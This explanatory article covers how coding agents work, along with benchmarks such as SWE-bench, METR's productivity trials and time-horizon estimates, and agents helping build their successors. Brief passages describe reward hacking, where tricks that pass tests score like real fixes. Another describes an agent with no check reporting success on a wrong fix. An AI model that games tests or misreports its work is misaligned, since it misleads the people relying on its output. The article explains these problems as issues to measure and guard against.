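# Coding agents on large codebases and long-running jobs, and their use in building their own tools and successors

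## What a coding agent is and how it works

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do software work. The model reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, checks the results, and continues until the job is done or something stops it. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which programmers can start from a terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer.

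Earlier coding assistants proposed a line or a block of code, and a person pasted it in, ran it and reported any errors. An agent does these steps itself. This is a small convenience for a ten-line fix but matters much more for jobs with hundreds of steps. Jobs have also grown quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model in late 2026, describes engineering work that runs for days and sometimes involves more than a thousand agents. Such work is difficult because a codebase (all of a project's source code) is often far larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long job produces more history than the model can hold.

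### From model to agent

The model at the center of a coding agent only continues text. It works in tokens, chunks of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. An English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The model calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

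The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can process at once, including its own output. The leading models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states, so each request must include any information about the job that the model needs beyond what it learned in training.

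A language model only produces text, so it relies on other software to open files and run commands. Each request to the model includes a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required details. The model can answer with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in those details. In Codex, the basic tool is called "shell", and a call to it gives a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Ordinary software reads the call, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

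The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Before the user's first message reaches the model, Codex adds general instructions, the tool list, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions for the project, and the name of the current folder. A harness can also refuse a tool call. The model then receives the refusal as the tool's result, and typically tries another way or reports that it is stuck. The same model in two harnesses therefore makes two different agents, and a coding agent's test score measures the model and harness together.

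### One bug fix, step by step

Coding agents record, review and test changes to code in much the same way as human programmers, and the same terms apply. A *repository* is a project's files together with the record of changes to them. A *commit* is one saved set of changes in that record. A *branch* is a separate line of commits, where someone can work without disturbing the main version. A *merge conflict* occurs when two branches change the same lines differently, so the software cannot combine them and someone has to decide what to keep. A *pull request* is a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run the code and check that it gives the right results.

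Suppose a shop's website logs customers out at midnight, no matter how recently they signed in, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it.

1. The model asks for a search of the repository for the word "expires". The harness runs the search and returns nine matching lines in four files.
2. The model asks to read the likeliest file. One line there makes every session end with the calendar day.
3. The model asks for an edit, so that a session ends 24 hours after sign-in.
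4. The model asks to run the test suite. 211 tests pass and one fails: it expected a session of 86,400 seconds and got 86,400,000.
5. The failure message is now part of the text, and it gives the cause away. The new line counts in milliseconds, while the rest of the program counts in seconds. The model asks for a second edit.
6. The model runs the tests again, and all 212 pass.
7. The model writes a short account of the fix with no tool call in it. The harness ends the loop and hands control back to the programmer.

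Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a simpler example, in which the model runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups such steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which it says blend together in practice.

The fourth step matters most because, without a test to run, the model would probably have stopped after the third step with a wrong fix and reported success. The harness would not have prevented this, since it ends the loop whenever the model stops asking for tools, whether or not the bug is gone. Anthropic notes that on long unattended runs, an agent with no check to run has only its own judgment to decide when the work is finished. A harness can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but Anthropic's kit for building agents sets neither cap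 by default, and a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

Developers train models to do this well, largely through reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, because learning to predict text is not enough. A training environment consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the result, for instance a repository with a known bug and a set of tests meant to pass only if the bug is fixed correctly. The model attempts the task several times, and its attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the choices in the two passing attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable.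 Each attempt's influence is proportional to the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.75 for a pass and 0.25 for a failure. Over many thousands of tasks, habits such as rerunning the tests after an edit become more frequent if they tend to precede a pass. The method scales well with code because nobody has to mark the individual steps. But the score rewards anything that passes the tests, so a trick that passes scores as well as a correct fix. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

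### Why size and length are hard

Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, before its developers moved it to another programming language in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes this figure from Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. Google Cloud's *Long context* equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens a line. Most real lines are shorter, and some hold only a closing bracket, so 10 tokens a line is a reasonable rough guess. At that rate, Bun would come to about 5.4 million tokens, more than five times a context window of one million tokens. At Google's rate, it would be nearly 11 million.

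Even when a codebase fits inside the context window, the model may not find everything it needs there. Google Cloud reports that its Gemini models find a single planted fact in a long text about 99% of the time, but that accuracy drops when there are several facts to find. Programming usually requires finding several, since a change to one function may affect every place that uses it. In practice, then, an agent searches, opens a handful of files and works from those, so it can miss a relevant file that it had no reason to open.

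Length is a separate problem, and a small project can have it too. Suppose that each step of a job adds 2,000 tokens to the history: the model's tool call, the harness's reply, perhaps part of a file. After 100 steps the history stands at 200,000 tokens, which fits easily. But the model forgets everything between requests, so the harness resends the whole history each time. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth, and the total is

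2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

For *n* steps of *t* tokens each, the total read is *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. This total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job with four times as many steps involves about sixteen times as much reading.

Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated computation. Each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds a little at the end, so the model provider can store the results of its computation on the earlier part and reuse them. Only the new tokens then need full processing. According to Bolin, caching makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the conversation's length rather than to its square.

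Providers still charge the customer for every cached token at every step, though at a reduced rate. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra per million input tokens as $8 for ordinary tokens, $0.40 for cached ones and $10 for storing new ones for half an hour. The table applies those prices to the example, leaving out the charge for the model's output and assuming that the cache never fails.

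| Steps | History at the end (tokens) | Total read (tokens) | Input cost without cache | Input cost with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 | $0.88 | $0.24 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $81 | $6 |
| 400 | 800,000 | 160.4 million | $1,283 | $72 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 100-step job to about one-thirteenth. Going from 100 steps to 400 still multiplies the cached bill by twelve, because part of the cost grows with the square of the number of steps. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same $8 input price but charges half as much for cached tokens, at $0.20 per million, or one-fortieth of the ordinary rate.

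The saving depends on an exact match from the first token. If anything changes near the top of the text, the model has to process everything after it again. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next, which was enough to cause cache misses. Switching to another model in the middle of a job has the same effect, and so does a long enough pause, because stored results expire. Harness designers have therefore learned to append new information rather than revise earlier text. When the user moves to another folder, Codex leaves the old folder's name in place and appends a message with the new one. If a programmer edits a file that Claude has already read, Claude Code keeps the outdated copy in the history and adds a note that the file has changed.

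The Bun rewrite shows the same pattern on a very large job. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's figures of 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, at an estimated cost of $165,000. Together, the agents read about 14,000 times the length of the original program. The estimated cost is consistent with prices per million tokens of $10 for uncached input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, the input cost about $131,000 and would have cost about $779,000 without a cache.

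Caching does not free space in the context window, because a cached token takes up as much room as an uncached one. At 2,000 tokens a step, a million-token window is full after 500 steps. A longer job needs a way to keep less history in its window, such as compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary, or subagents, which do part of the job in their own windows.

### The agent-building loop

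Coding agents can build tools, harnesses and training environments because these are all software. The agent-building loop is the use of agents to build or improve the tools, harnesses, training environments and models of later agents. It is different from the agent loop, which is the cycle of tool calls inside a single job. The term applies however much of the work people do in each turn, and whether or not each turn makes the next one faster. The agent-building loop has three levels, based on what the agents change.

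The lowest level is an agent's workspace and tools, which include the files, notes, scripts and automatic checks it works with. Claude Code, for example, lets Claude keep notes on a user's corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of every later session. An agent may also write a script that tests one awkward part of a program and leave it for the next agent to use. None of this changes the model's weights, so any improvement in later agents comes from the better text and tools they start with.

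At the second level, agents change the harness, which affects how every job runs. Bun is again an example, because Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite, and Claude Code has run on the new version since a release of June 17, 2026. A Claude model thus wrote much of the software that runs the harness for later Claude models. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, which made Claude Code start only 10% faster on Linux.

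The third level is the training of later models, and it is the only level at which the weights change. Agents can write training environments, prepare data, speed up the training software, or run experiments that developers use to decide how to train the next model. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for this kind of work, including ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. Results at this level take longer and are harder to attribute. A programmer can try a new script within minutes, but developers see the effect of a new training environment only after a training run, mixed with the effects of everything else they changed.

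## 2021 to mid-2025: from completing lines to working in a terminal

### Completing the next line

On June 29, 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, announced Copilot, a programming assistant. It worked inside a code editor and suggested completions for the line or function at the programmer's cursor. It ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had made by training its language model GPT-3 further on code, including 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories. OpenAI's 2025 coding agent, also called Codex, is a different product.

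OpenAI presented Codex as a way to make programmers faster, not to replace them. The model solved about 37% of the programming problems in OpenAI's evaluation set, and the company's researchers found that it struggled with requests involving several steps.

Within those limits, Copilot seemed to help. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a controlled trial in which freelance developers using it finished an assigned, self-contained task 56% faster. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

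### The agents of 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which took a goal from the user and ran the model in an agent loop. Users soon found that it repeated itself, drifted from its goal and ran up charges without finishing, though many enthusiasts had believed that autonomy mostly required letting a good model run. Such loops worked better when each action had a clear result. In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent called Voyager wrote small programs and kept the ones that worked.

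Nobody had a good way to measure progress on real software either. HumanEval, the usual test at the time, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. A model could score well on it and still be useless in a project with thousands of files.

### SWE-bench: real bug reports as a test

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from work programmers had already done. On GitHub, users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, which contributors may then resolve with pull requests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged into the main codebase, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing,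 which left 2,294.

The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The patch counts as a solution if the fail-to-pass tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The median task has 51 of the latter, which check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The average issue has 195 words and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the human fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

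In the first SWE-bench tests, a keyword search chose some files and the model wrote its patch in one go. The model couldn't open other files or run anything, so these systems were not agents. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%.

The search caused part of the problem. When limited to 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. But when the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human had edited, its score rose only to 4.8%, and cutting those files down to the lines around the fix raised it only to 5.9%. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens helped the search find more of the right files, but the extra text lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%.

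These numbers make Auto-GPT's troubles less surprising. A loop adds text at every step, and the models of 2023 performed worse as the text got longer. They also couldn't take in much text. Jimenez and colleagues list a limit of 32,768 tokens for the version of GPT-4 they used, which 16 steps of 2,000 tokens each would nearly fill. Because they expected slow progress, the researchers also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that were more self-contained, so that the full set would not discourage developers of early systems.

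### SWE-agent: commands designed for a model

In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own editor, terminal and web browser, and many imitators followed. By then, most of the group behind SWE-bench were studying how much an agent's results depend on the commands available to it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) did not change the model's weights but redesigned what they called the agent-computer interface, meaning the agent's commands and the format of their output.

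The SWE-agent paper bases its design on the observation that programmers avoid working in a bare terminal when they can, and instead use editors that show line numbers, underline mistakes and jump between files. To change a few lines, a model given only a terminal had to rewrite the whole file or compose a cryptic search-and-replace command, and neither method displayed the result. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and one command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the new version. If the edit would break the file's syntax, SWE-agent rejects it and returns the error. A search with more than 50 results returns a request for a narrower search. To save room, SWE-agent reduces all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

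SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. The best earlier result was 3.8%, from Claude 3 Opus with keyword search. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 1.31% with keyword search, so it solved more than nine times as many tasks once it could look around, run code and try again. The average cost rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

Part of that gain came from running the model in a loop. To isolate the effect of the interface, the researchers also ran GPT-4 Turbo in an ordinary terminal on SWE-bench Lite, where it solved 11.0% of the tasks. They then removed or changed SWE-agent's features one at a time.

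| Version tested with GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |

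Three percentage points is only nine tasks out of 300, so the smaller differences may be partly chance. The agent did worse with a search command that stepped through matches one by one, as many editors for people do, than with no special search command. It tended to go through every match, rather than skimming as a person would, until it had used up its budget or its context window.

The researchers also found that agents easily got stuck. Just over half of the runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. Agents attempting an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a single failure. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected that a larger budget would not help much. This was a reasonable inference from GPT-4 Turbo's behavior, but it did not hold for later models,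 which developers now leave running for hours or days.

### Agentless: the case for a fixed pipeline

Two months later, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) asked whether the agent was necessary and made three criticisms of agents. They depend on tools that are hard to design and easy to misuse. They choose their own next steps, often badly, and a run of 30 or 40 turns is hard to debug. And models are poor at recognizing irrelevant or misleading feedback, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

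Agentless still uses a language model, but ordinary software decides what happens next, in the same order every time:

1. *Localization.* The model sees the project's tree of file names and lists the likeliest files, and a similarity search adds others. Next it sees only the names of the functions and classes in those files and picks some. Finally it reads the full code of these and chooses the places to edit.
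2. *Repair.* The model writes several alternative patches for those places.
3. *Validation.* The model writes tests meant to reproduce the reported bug. The software runs these and the project's existing tests on each patch, ranks the patches and submits the best.

Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent of the time, at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent had solved 18.0% at an average cost of $1.67. The results were months apart and models were improving quickly, so the design alone may not explain the gap. Still, the result counted against the view that the gains came from autonomy. OpenAI chose Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

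*PatchPilot* (2025) notes that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis or its patches if all the patches fail validation. In the earlier example of customers logged out at midnight, a failed test led the agent from a wrong fix to the right one. A fixed pipeline could only discard the bad patch, and would fail unless one of its other patches was correct. The pipeline also suits only one kind of job. Because it always localizes, repairs and validates, it cannot move a project to another programming language.

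Agents became the standard design for products. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists 14 tools released between March 2024 and July 2025 that inspect a repository, edit it, run commands and respond to errors. Researchers kept using the pipeline for longer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a model whose developers still used a simplified version of Agentless in December 2025, partly because it let them use reinforcement learning to train a single skill, writing the patch.

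Xia and colleagues were probably right about the models of 2024. Two of their three complaints concerned the models' judgment, and developers have since trained models at length on choosing steps and recovering from errors. Better training probably also made SWE-agent's special commands less necessary. The basic tool in OpenAI's Codex agent is a plain shell, the kind of interface that GPT-4 Turbo had handled badly. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it by running old and new models through both designs.

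### SWE-bench Verified reaches its ceiling

Xia and colleagues also read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that the issue contained the exact fix in 4.3% of them, lacked critical information in 10.0%, and included a misleading solution in 5.0%. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version with 500 tasks that came out in August 2024. It was meant to remove faults such as vague descriptions, software that was hard to set up, and tests so specific that they could reject a correct fix, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). For about two years, nearly every announcement of a new coding model included a SWE-bench Verified score.

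The benchmark no longer separates the best models. A November 2026 comparison in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a difference of one task in 500. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5 leads by almost 15 points on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, with 79.2% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.6%.

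With about 20 tasks left unsolved, a few faulty tests or lucky runs can decide the ranking. Models may also have memorized the fixes, since the issues and their fixes are public. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most models did about equally well on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. That result doesn't rule out memorization in models trained years later, whose training data may include every fix in the benchmark. Project maintainers would also reject about half of the patches that pass, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, so a high score overstates how often an agent's work would be accepted.

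### Agents move into the terminal

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed on April 16 with Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal, or command-line interface (CLI), and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Agents already existed in code editors. Cursor, an editor built around AI, had one from November 2024, and GitHub added an "agent mode" to Copilot in February 2025. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), however, coding agents became mainstream with the launch of Claude Code.

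A terminal has clear advantages for a language model, although most people find it forbidding. Everything in it is text, and Yang and colleagues noted that the models of 2024 lacked the visual ability to operate programs with windows and buttons. Most of the software programmers use to build, test and record their code already runs from typed commands, so one tool gives an agent access to nearly all of it. A terminal agent also works alongside any editor and on a remote server with no screen. Other programs can start it, which later made it easy to run many agents at once.

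The way people used the tools was changing too. Line completion needs an editor because the suggestion has to appear where the person is typing, but an agent that spends twenty minutes changing ten files doesn't need one, so it suited the terminal. The companies may have had other reasons for choosing the terminal, such as the relative ease of building a program without a graphical interface.

Use spread quickly. A survey cited in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that a quarter of professional developers used agents at least weekly. By February 2026, Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of all commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. That month, GitHub made its own terminal agent, Copilot CLI, generally available.

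### METR's trial: slower, but feeling faster

By mid-2025 most people in the field assumed that these tools saved time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 to test this. METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

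Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, in pieces of no more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after review. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not choose easier ones for the AI condition. The measure was

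*S* = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. *S* was estimated at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 when the developer could use it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

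The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. On average, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

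Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years.

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, so many readers suspected that inexperience caused the slowdown. Developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But splitting 16 people into groups leaves very few in each, and the researchers warn against relying on any one of these comparisons. Another objection is that participants knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have affected how they worked or reported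 their time. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* accepts this as the design's one significant departure from the ideal, but notes that there is no way to give developers a placebo coding assistant.

A more serious question is how far the result extends. Becker and colleagues say it is compatible with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and earlier research is consistent with this. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The average gain was 26%, mostly among junior staff, and senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Becker and colleagues distrust the outcome measures in such trials because AI can raise the number of pull requests just by leading developers to split their work into smaller pieces. They also note that the task in the 56% Copilot experiment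 was a very basic web server, many examples of which were probably in the model's training data.

The trial is therefore decent evidence that early-2025 tools slowed down experts on their own large projects. It provides little evidence about beginners or the terminal agents that were just coming out. Its most lasting finding may be the gap of almost 40 percentage points between how much the developers believed the tools changed their speed and the measured change, since most claims about AI and productivity are based on what people believe.

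### The follow-up and the evidence since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The estimates suggested that AI tools made developers faster, rather than slower as in the first study.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
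|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Tasks had also become hard to time because people worked on something else while an agent ran.

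The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, though it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favor AI.

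No later randomized trial of this kind appears to have been published, perhaps partly because it is hard to find people willing to work without AI. The largest body of newer evidence is observational. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who had not adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools, and found that the adopters merged 24% more than predicted. When they repeated the analysis with a start date before the rollout, they found no effect. However, the engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, and the authors work for a company that sells one of them.

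Counting merged pull requests can also overstate how much software gets finished. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside the developer were associated with 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more software releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the human steps that follow writing the code. The measured effect can therefore be many times larger or smaller depending on the measure chosen, and Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in the research on AI coding assistants.

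Developers still estimate far larger gains than any measured in the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported increase in speed was threefold, and the reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the results of the first trial.

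## 2025 to 2026: measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR's productivity trials measured people working with an agent. METR also gives agents whole tasks to do alone and estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR expects an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

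Unlike a score on SWE-bench Verified, a time horizon has no upper limit. It is also easier to interpret, since it is hard to tell from a ten-point rise in a test score what new work an agent can do. METR's chart of time horizons also influenced people outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development.

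### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, who work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents.

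A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that people typically made about four attempts per task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

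Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR's staff review runs that look like reward hacking before they accept the scores. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*),

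where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fitting program chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible, and it gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of *β*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1, an agent would succeed on two-thirds of its attempts at tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of its attempts at tasks twice as long. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, and going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. On a graph with a logarithmic time axis, the formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

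A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense in light of the earlier ones. An agent with a horizon of a few hours may therefore work for days on a job that splits into small pieces.

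METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. But an engineer who already knew the project might need much less time. This helps explain why AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first productivity trial, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, had a 50% horizon of about an hour.

### From minutes to half a day

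*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a 2025 summary with the same title, METR wrote that agents seemed to fail more because they had trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than because they lacked the skill or knowledge for any single step.

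METR released version 1.1 of its estimates in January 2026, after enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The first four rows of the table come from that release. The last row combines METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with the interval from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
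|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures are not perfectly comparable because only the one for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made in March 2026. The correction fixed a mistake in METR's curve fitting and lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

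The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In the January release, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks: the old suite had given 165 days from 2023 and 109 from 2024. But the doubling time shortens with later starting dates in both suites, so the new tasks alone do not explain the apparent acceleration.

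The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of results from both shorter and longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. A few more successes or failures can therefore move the horizon by hours, and METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

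METR also recalculated the horizon under other reasonable choices. The table applies its estimated effects to the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Fit a different type of curve | as low as 8 hours |
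| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

All four changes lower the estimate, but none lowers it below the confidence interval. Twelve hours is therefore probably somewhat high, though even seven hours would have been a record for a publicly available model.

Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR could measure well. METR added an early version of the model in May 2026 and warned that its suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's result at roughly 16 hours.

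### What the curve suggests about failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so the 80% horizon is often more useful. It is also much shorter. METR estimates it at about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The size of this gap is a clue to why agents fail.

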